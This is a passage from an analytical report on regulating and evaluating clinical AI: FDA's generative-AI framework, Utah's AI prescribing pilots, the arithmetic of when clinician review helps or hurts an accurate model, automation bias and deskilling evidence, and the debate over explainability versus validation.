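Accuracy can also fall after a hospital has tested a model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the same hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the first wave of Covid-19 changed its mix of patients and the model began to raise too many false alarms. Staff noticed the problem because they received the alerts and could see that they were wrong. If an autonomous system began to clear sick patients, nobody would be checking their results, and the hospital might not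 find out until some of them came back.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes testing before sale even harder. FDA explains that companies normally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the possible conversations with a generative system may be too numerous for this (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out some ideas. It is not guidance and changes no policy. It does not specify what evidence FDA now expects from companies, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

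FDA would place each function of a product on two axes: how independently the software acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy.

Autonomy alone does not put a product at the top of the risk scale. In FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only advises people with chest pain whether to go to hospital also ranks high, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its ranking. Advising everyone to go would also count as a failure.

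A product's position on the two axes of FDA's grid would help determine how much evidence its maker needs. The grid does not appear to rule out autonomy even where a mistake could be severe, but it does not specify how accurate a system must be to act autonomously. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

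#### Testing modelled on clinicians' training

Medical schools test students on a range of knowledge and skills, rather than on every patient they might meet, and then supervise them in practice. The FDA is considering a similar approach for AI, drawing on proposals to license AI like clinicians.

A product would first go through benchmarking, a large set of tests that involve no patient care. Innolitics lists ten areas, including whether the system recognises emergencies, reports uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when a question is reworded. Systems that carry out several steps on their own would also have to stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model underneath it.

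The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The least demanding method uses past patients' data. Others include silent, or shadow, deployment, conversations with actors playing patients, and clinicians' judgments of the system's output in real cases. The most demanding method is a study that follows patients forward in time. FDA says not every product would need one.

Medical training is an imperfect comparison because an examiner can assume that a student who solves a hard problem can also solve an easier version of it, while a language model may fail when a few words change. FDA's tests with reworded questions address this, but they can only sample the ways a model might fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the idea of "competency" because it suggests a general ability the system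 may not have, and prefers testing each task the product is meant to perform. The Chamber is an interested party, since it represents device makers among other businesses, but its objection is convincing because the retinopathy trial proved accuracy at only one task.

#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the main options for monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

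Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a pre-sale study tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The Michigan experience supports the point about monitoring. But Innolitics also expects the exchange to save companies money and time, and it sells regulatory services to them.

The drawback of this exchange is that patients will use the product while its maker is still finding out how safe it is. Monitoring also has to include following up with patients, because a company could repeat a benchmark every night without learning that a patient reassured by its product later had a stroke. And the exchange protects patients only if the FDA is prepared to restrict or withdraw a product when the results are bad.

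Lenz says FDA has previously suggested accepting less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring in use for other devices, but has been reluctant to do it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. When FDA asked separately about measuring the performance of AI devices in use, Healthcare Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the measuring, and device companies opposed new requirements. That opposition would be hard to justify if companies also want less testing before sale, because the monitoring is supposed to replace that testing.

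The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It also fears abrupt boundaries, where a small difference in wording would bring much heavier requirements and companies would design products to avoid the boundary instead of to address the risk. In November, Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate's health committee, was taking comments on a draft bill that would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

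It is unclear whether FDA has authorised any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics says that FDA cleared a generative device, UpDoc, in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational system that follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. The reports may differ because they date from different times. An autonomous generative system would be a large step beyond UpDoc.

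### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets companies apply for temporary relief from state laws to test AI services. In January 2026, without waiting for FDA, it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

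The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It covers about 190 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew controlled substances or injectable drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Each renewal costs $4.

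In the first phase, however, a physician has to authorise every renewal. This phase covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug according to Becker's Hospital Review, but the first 250 patients according to Healthesystems. Physicians would then check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the results so far come from AI recommendations that a physician had to authorise.

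#### What the results show

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

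Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72, and the first physician would have hesitated over six or seven. After the second opinion, about two would still have had no physician's support.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known about it. Utah has started an independent evaluation, which could address the physicians' ties to Doctronic more easily than their reliance on the AI's information.

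State of Utah slides report that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a reasonable benchmark, but agreement on a decision does not show that patients did well as a result.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no notifications of serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misleading the system, though hard limits prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients. These findings give little support to a Doctronic founder's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than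 a human doctor".

#### The objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after it took effect. In April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes the board's warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years".

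The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot, replying that a physician reviews every refill in the first phase and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the board's point about the later phases, when most patients would get a renewal without any physician looking at their case. The state has since strengthened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and set up a joint working group with the board.

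Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, worries about "scope creep". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises her argument that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% figure will have come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using. The state says it is in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

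#### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a refill pilot from August AI and one from Expect Fitness that drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The third, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI chooses a treatment and writes the first prescription. It assesses acne from a face scan and medical history, and can prescribe eight creams and other skin treatments.

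HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which will become lighter as the pilot grows.

| Nolla patients | What the physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
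| Next 400 | Prescriptions already sent, once a week |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

These numbers are small for proving that serious mistakes are rare. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers find none in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they find none in 250, about 1.2%. Later spot-checks can also miss serious mistakes. If ten prescriptions in a thousand contained one, a random 10% sample would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten.

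This may be acceptable for acne creams, since Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much weaker proof for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine alone. But he told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he does not consider "simply performing a diagnostic test" to be the practice of medicine. His view would allow the retinopathy system, which sends patients to a doctor, but not Nolla's, which sends them to a pharmacy.

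## Does a clinician's review make an accurate model's decisions better or worse?

The idea behind "augmented" intelligence is that people and AI together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) calls this the "fundamental theorem of informatics" and reports that AI has invalidated it. On some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems have outperformed people who had access to the same systems.

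Whether a clinician's review helps depends on how accurate the model is, how often she overrides it when it is wrong, and how often she overrides it when it is right.

### When overrides help

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a mole needs a biopsy. Let *a* be the probability that the model is right, *d* the probability that the clinician overrides it when it is wrong, and *f* the probability that she overrides it when it is right. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. The final decision is therefore correct if the model was right and she let it stand, or if the model was wrong and she overrode it:

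final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Her review gains (1 − *a*)*d* correct decisions and loses *af*, so it helps only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

For a model that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, because she sees 19 right outputs for every wrong one.

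Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 cases, of which the model gets 950 right and 50 wrong, and she corrects 20 errors by overriding 40% of the wrong outputs. If she also overrides 3% of the right outputs, she introduces 28.5 errors on average, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. If she overrides only 1% of the right outputs, she introduces 9.5 errors on average, and accuracy rises to 96.05%. Her review lowers accuracy if she overrides more than about 2.1% of the right outputs.

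| Model's accuracy | *d*/*f* must exceed | Highest *f* that does no damage if *d* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A clinician whose review improves a model's decisions this year could make them worse after a software update, even if she works the same way.

The condition holds exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, 20 of 48.5 overrides are right when *f* is 3%, and 20 of 29.5 when it is 1%. A hospital could check this from its records if it knew who had been right each time. This is often hard to know, since nobody biopsies a mole that the clinician has declared harmless.

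A clinician who is less accurate than the model can still improve its decisions. She can keep *f* low by stepping in only when she has information the model lacks, as Adam Hart did in Henderson when he saw the dialysis catheter. If she always imposed her own opinion, the final accuracy would be hers, and patients would be worse off. Improving the model's decisions is harder if its mistakes fall mostly on cases that clinicians also find hard, because *d* will then be low.

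### Counting harm instead of errors

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. To account for differences in harm, we can multiply the right-hand side by the average harm of an error the clinician introduces, divided by the average harm of an error she corrects.

Whether her review helps then depends on which of the model's calls she overrides. If she overrides it only when it calls a mole harmless, she corrects missed melanomas, and her mistaken overrides lead to unnecessary biopsies. If a missed melanoma counts as ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, then at an *f* of 3% she removes 200 units of harm and adds 28.5, so her review is well worth having even though it lowers accuracy.

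Suppose she overrides the model only when it recommends a biopsy. At an *f* of 1%, she spares 20 patients an unnecessary biopsy but misses 9.5 melanomas, which removes 20 units of harm and adds 95. Accuracy rises to 96.05%, but patients are worse off. The factor of ten is invented, and people will disagree about the real one, but any comparison of plain accuracy assumes that a missed melanoma is no more harmful than an unnecessary biopsy.

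A model's accuracy also doesn't always indicate how harmful its mistakes are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

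### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

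The review reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone, person or AI. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it.

One research team found both patterns with the same set-up. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an accurate model makes it harder for reviewers to improve decisions, both because it raises the ratio they have to reach and because it tends to be better at the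 task than they are.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. It also slightly overstates the shortfall, since the higher of two noisy scores is usually a little too high by chance. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews agree, and they share hardly any studies.

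The best-known medical example is the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the median score by an adjusted two points, with a margin of error from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. The Nature Medicine comment lists two later trials of the same kind, one by Goh's group on treatment decisions and one by McDuff and colleagues on lists of possible diagnoses.

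| Task | Physicians | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases (Goh, 2024) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five cases (Goh, 2025) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lists of diagnoses, 302 published cases (McDuff, 2025) | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the trial on treatment decisions, physicians using GPT-4 performed nearly as well as the model alone, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that they took about two minutes longer per case.

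These trials do not measure *d* and *f*. In Goh's trials, physicians used the chatbot as they liked and were not given a single output to accept or reject. Some may have dismissed a correct answer, and others may have phrased their questions too poorly to get one. Goh and colleagues suggested both explanations, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither.

Newer models have widened the gap. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024. In one experiment, the model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses for 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department, using the written record at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had produced them. At triage, the model named the right diagnosis or something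 very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By the time of admission, when much more was known, it reached 81.6%, compared with 78.9% and 69.7%.

In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the five cases from Goh's trial on treatment decisions. Its median score was 89%. In Goh's trial, the medians were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it.

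Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, who thinks the near tie between 41% and 42% suggests that doctors were deferring to GPT-4. That is possible, but the averages could also be this close if the doctors and the model got different questions wrong. Xing's stronger criticism is that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong. Without that analysis, a hospital cannot tell where a reviewer would be most useful.

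Brodeur and colleagues also didn't test physicians who were using o1, so their results cannot show whether review would have improved its answers. Five of the eight studies in the Nature Medicine comment didn't test physicians working with a model either. They show that models can beat physicians on written cases, which makes it more urgent to find out whether review helps.

### How clinicians respond to wrong outputs

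Experiments on automation bias get closer to *d*, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned one with physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

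Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot.

The second group did better against the errors than the headline result suggests. Their recommendations were sound in three cases, half of the total. If they did as well as the first group on those three, they reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations. This rough estimate overstates how well they reviewed the advice, because some of them never looked at the wrong recommendations.

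The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. Other experiments suggest that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. A biased model had the same effect in the 2023 experiment that Mia Bonta cited for her California bill. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem is not limited to AI.

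An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, lets us estimate both *d* and *f*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Model accuracy above which their review does damage |
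|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column shows the result of applying the override condition to Dratsch's figures, counting a wrong output as corrected only if the radiologist chose the right category. The supposed AI was right in 70% of the 40 cases. Only the very experienced group would have improved on that, to about 71%.

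When a model is accurate, radiologists lose more accuracy by departing from its correct advice (first column) than by following its wrong advice (middle column). Most discussion of this experiment concerns the second kind of error. Even the most experienced readers departed from a correct suggestion almost 18% of the time. If they did the same with a model that was right in 95% of cases, their final accuracy would be about 80%.

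That figure is far too pessimistic for a real clinic. The readings had no consequences for patients, neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, and radiologists would probably depart less often from a model they had come to trust. But that trust would probably also make them slower to notice its mistakes. Telling clinicians to be more or less sceptical tends to move *d* and *f* in the same direction, but patients need one to rise and the other to fall.

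A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez summarises, ten readers from the British breast screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The study still gives a good reason not to estimate *d* from clinicians' unaided performance, since seeing the AI's output changes how they examine the images.

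One way to raise *d* without raising *f* as much is to show the reviewer which outputs most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, using ChatGPT-5.1 and again planting errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The method may work less well outside the experiment, because other models will often spot an error that a researcher has inserted but may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the light would be green.

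### When AI and radiologists share the work

The strongest evidence from real care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. Its final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

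In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that only one radiologist read about 90% of examinations.

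| | AI and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether the AI group had many more cancers between screenings, which would mean that the new method was missing them. The researchers had set the limit at 20% more. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method passed. The trial does not establish that AI reduces these cancers.

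It also leaves open how much the extra detection helps women. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused illness, so detecting them would be overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

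Studies of routine screening found similar results, though they did not randomly assign women as MASAI did. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell.

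The MASAI trial shows that radiologists using AI did better than two radiologists without it. It cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions, because every examination had at least one human reader. The trial is therefore not proof that humans and AI work best together, although it is often cited as such. A health service would need a comparison with AI alone before removing the last reader or insisting on keeping one.

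MASAI does suggest that how people and AI divide the work matters. In most of the experiments above, a person reviewed a complete answer from the AI, but in MASAI the software also decided where a second reviewer would be most useful. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain the improvement.

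*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set risk level then went to a consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This avoids the problem in the eye-tracking study, because radiologists can't become less careful when the AI flags nothing if they don't know its result. The AI can also add a case for discussion but never dismiss one. However, radiologists still read every examination and have more cases to discuss.

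### From simulated cases to real patients

| Study | Cases | What the researchers measured | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | Written cases | Reasoning score | Yes | Yes |
| Brodeur, emergency department | Records of real patients | Diagnoses, as judged by physicians | No | Yes |
| Dratsch | Test mammograms | Correct category | Yes | Simulated |
| MASAI | Women at screening | Cancers found at and between screenings | Yes | No |

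None of these studies measured both clinicians with AI and AI alone on patients in real care. The arithmetic behind the override condition is sound, but we can't yet use these studies to estimate its values for a working hospital.

Wrong advice probably misleads clinicians in real care as it does in experiments, since the effect holds for images and text, for novices and experts, and in one study even after training. The size of the effect does not carry over, because researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases, far more than a good model would make, and participants knew that no patient would suffer. Clinicians who see one error in a hundred outputs could be less alert than these participants, but treating a real patient could also make them more careful.

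Models' lead over physicians on written cases carries over less well to patient care, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and recorded what mattered. Even the emergency records in Brodeur's study contained what nurses and doctors had noticed. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that the model gave second opinions on diagnosis and did not manage anyone's care.

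Two trials in real clinics suggest a milder reliance on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of specialists who did not. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which makes wholesale deference unlikely, at least where it would have changed the notes. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content, but that is too strong, because copying would leave little trace if the chatbot and the doctor would usually have reached the same conclusion.

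The other trial covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, reports that clinicians who used an AI consultation tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Fewer errors should lead to healthier patients but don't guarantee it, because an error may concern a cold that would have cleared up anyway, and a correct diagnosis does not help a patient who cannot get the drug.

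A direct test would randomly assign patients to a model's decision with or without a clinician's review, then follow their health. Few ethics committees would allow that for sepsis. It would be easier to justify for diabetic eye screening, where regulators have already allowed software to decide alone who needs a specialist.

### Can clinicians lose the skill to review?

The condition treats *d* as fixed, but *d* depends on skills that need practice. The main evidence that AI may erode these skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen in real time. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, which Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Topol counts 40 such trials, with an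 overall rise in detection of more than 20%. AI helps more reliably here than with written diagnostic puzzles, perhaps because a doctor can easily check a mark by looking at the spot again.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without the software after getting used to it. According to Sánchez, four Polish centres had introduced AI into routine practice but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

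The study measured something that matters to patients, during real procedures, and the fall is probably too large to be chance. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, and they had no comparison group of centres without it. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as the season, the workload or the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. If doctors kept the software for the patients they were most worried about, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could only adjust for what the centres had recorded.

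Even if AI did cause the fall, the study cannot show that the doctors had lost a skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the mark on the screen, and that habit might fade after a few weeks without it. Sánchez searched four databases for direct evidence of skill loss and found only this study. A better study would follow centres with and without AI over the same months and test the doctors again after a break from the software.

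Loss of skill matters for different reasons in different systems. A colonoscopy centre needs doctors who can work unaided when the software fails, whether or not they improve on it when it works. Where a clinician only reviews a model's outputs, a loss of skill would lower *d*, while improvements in the model would raise the ratio she had to reach. Her rate of agreement with the model might not reveal the loss.

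## Is proof of accuracy enough to justify following a model nobody can explain?

Medical bodies do not say what a dermatologist should do when her diagnosis of a mole differs from that of an opaque model with a better record. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views of when she is justified in relying on the model. On the validation view, she is justified if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the explanation view, she also needs a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced this output.

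The two views contradict each other, but both could be wrong. Validation might not be enough because it doesn't show that patients benefit, and an explanation wouldn't show that either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one side.

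### The case for validation

Alex John London defended the validation view in 2019, arguing that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A less accurate model leaves disease undetected in some patients and sends others for unnecessary tests. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote this passage to dispute it.

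Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results. A doctor could therefore trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system calculated it.

Reliability here depends on test results, on how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and on whether its outputs make sense given what experts know. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) gives the example of software that infers criminality from photographs of faces. Such software would fail this standard even if it did well in tests, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

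This requirement is sensible, but it is hard to apply to an opaque model. Any doctor knows that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. But doctors could not use that knowledge to challenge the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk until somebody discovered how the model treated asthma.

### The case for an explanation

Holm defends the explanation view by arguing that evidence-based medicine requires clinicians to interpret evidence and apply it to individual patients. He borrows an example in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the model is and what side effects to expect, but not why the model predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives.

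Holm concludes that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together, though he accepts that it may be enough for other decisions. His example, a woman choosing between operations, depends heavily on her values and consent. Reliable figures on how similar women fared after each operation might help her more than the model's reasoning would.

The explanation view is stronger when clinician and model disagree. Kempt and Nagel (2022) say that without reasons to examine, "a disagreement is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) quote them in *Critical Engagement* and describe a doctor who prefers one treatment while a transparent model recommends another. She sees that the patient's ethnicity influenced the recommendation, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the link had been irrelevant, she could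 have kept to her plan. With an opaque model, she could only have deferred to the recommendation or rejected it.

Lim and colleagues think this is a reason to prefer transparent models, but that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They count a model as transparent only if people can read it directly or its explanations closely match how it works. They admit that such explanations may not be possible for any opaque model worth using.

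### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

A typical drug trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or an alternative and compares their outcomes, whereas a typical validation study compares a model's outputs with the right answers. The validation study is closer to a study showing that a drug lowers blood pressure, which doesn't establish whether the drug prevents strokes.

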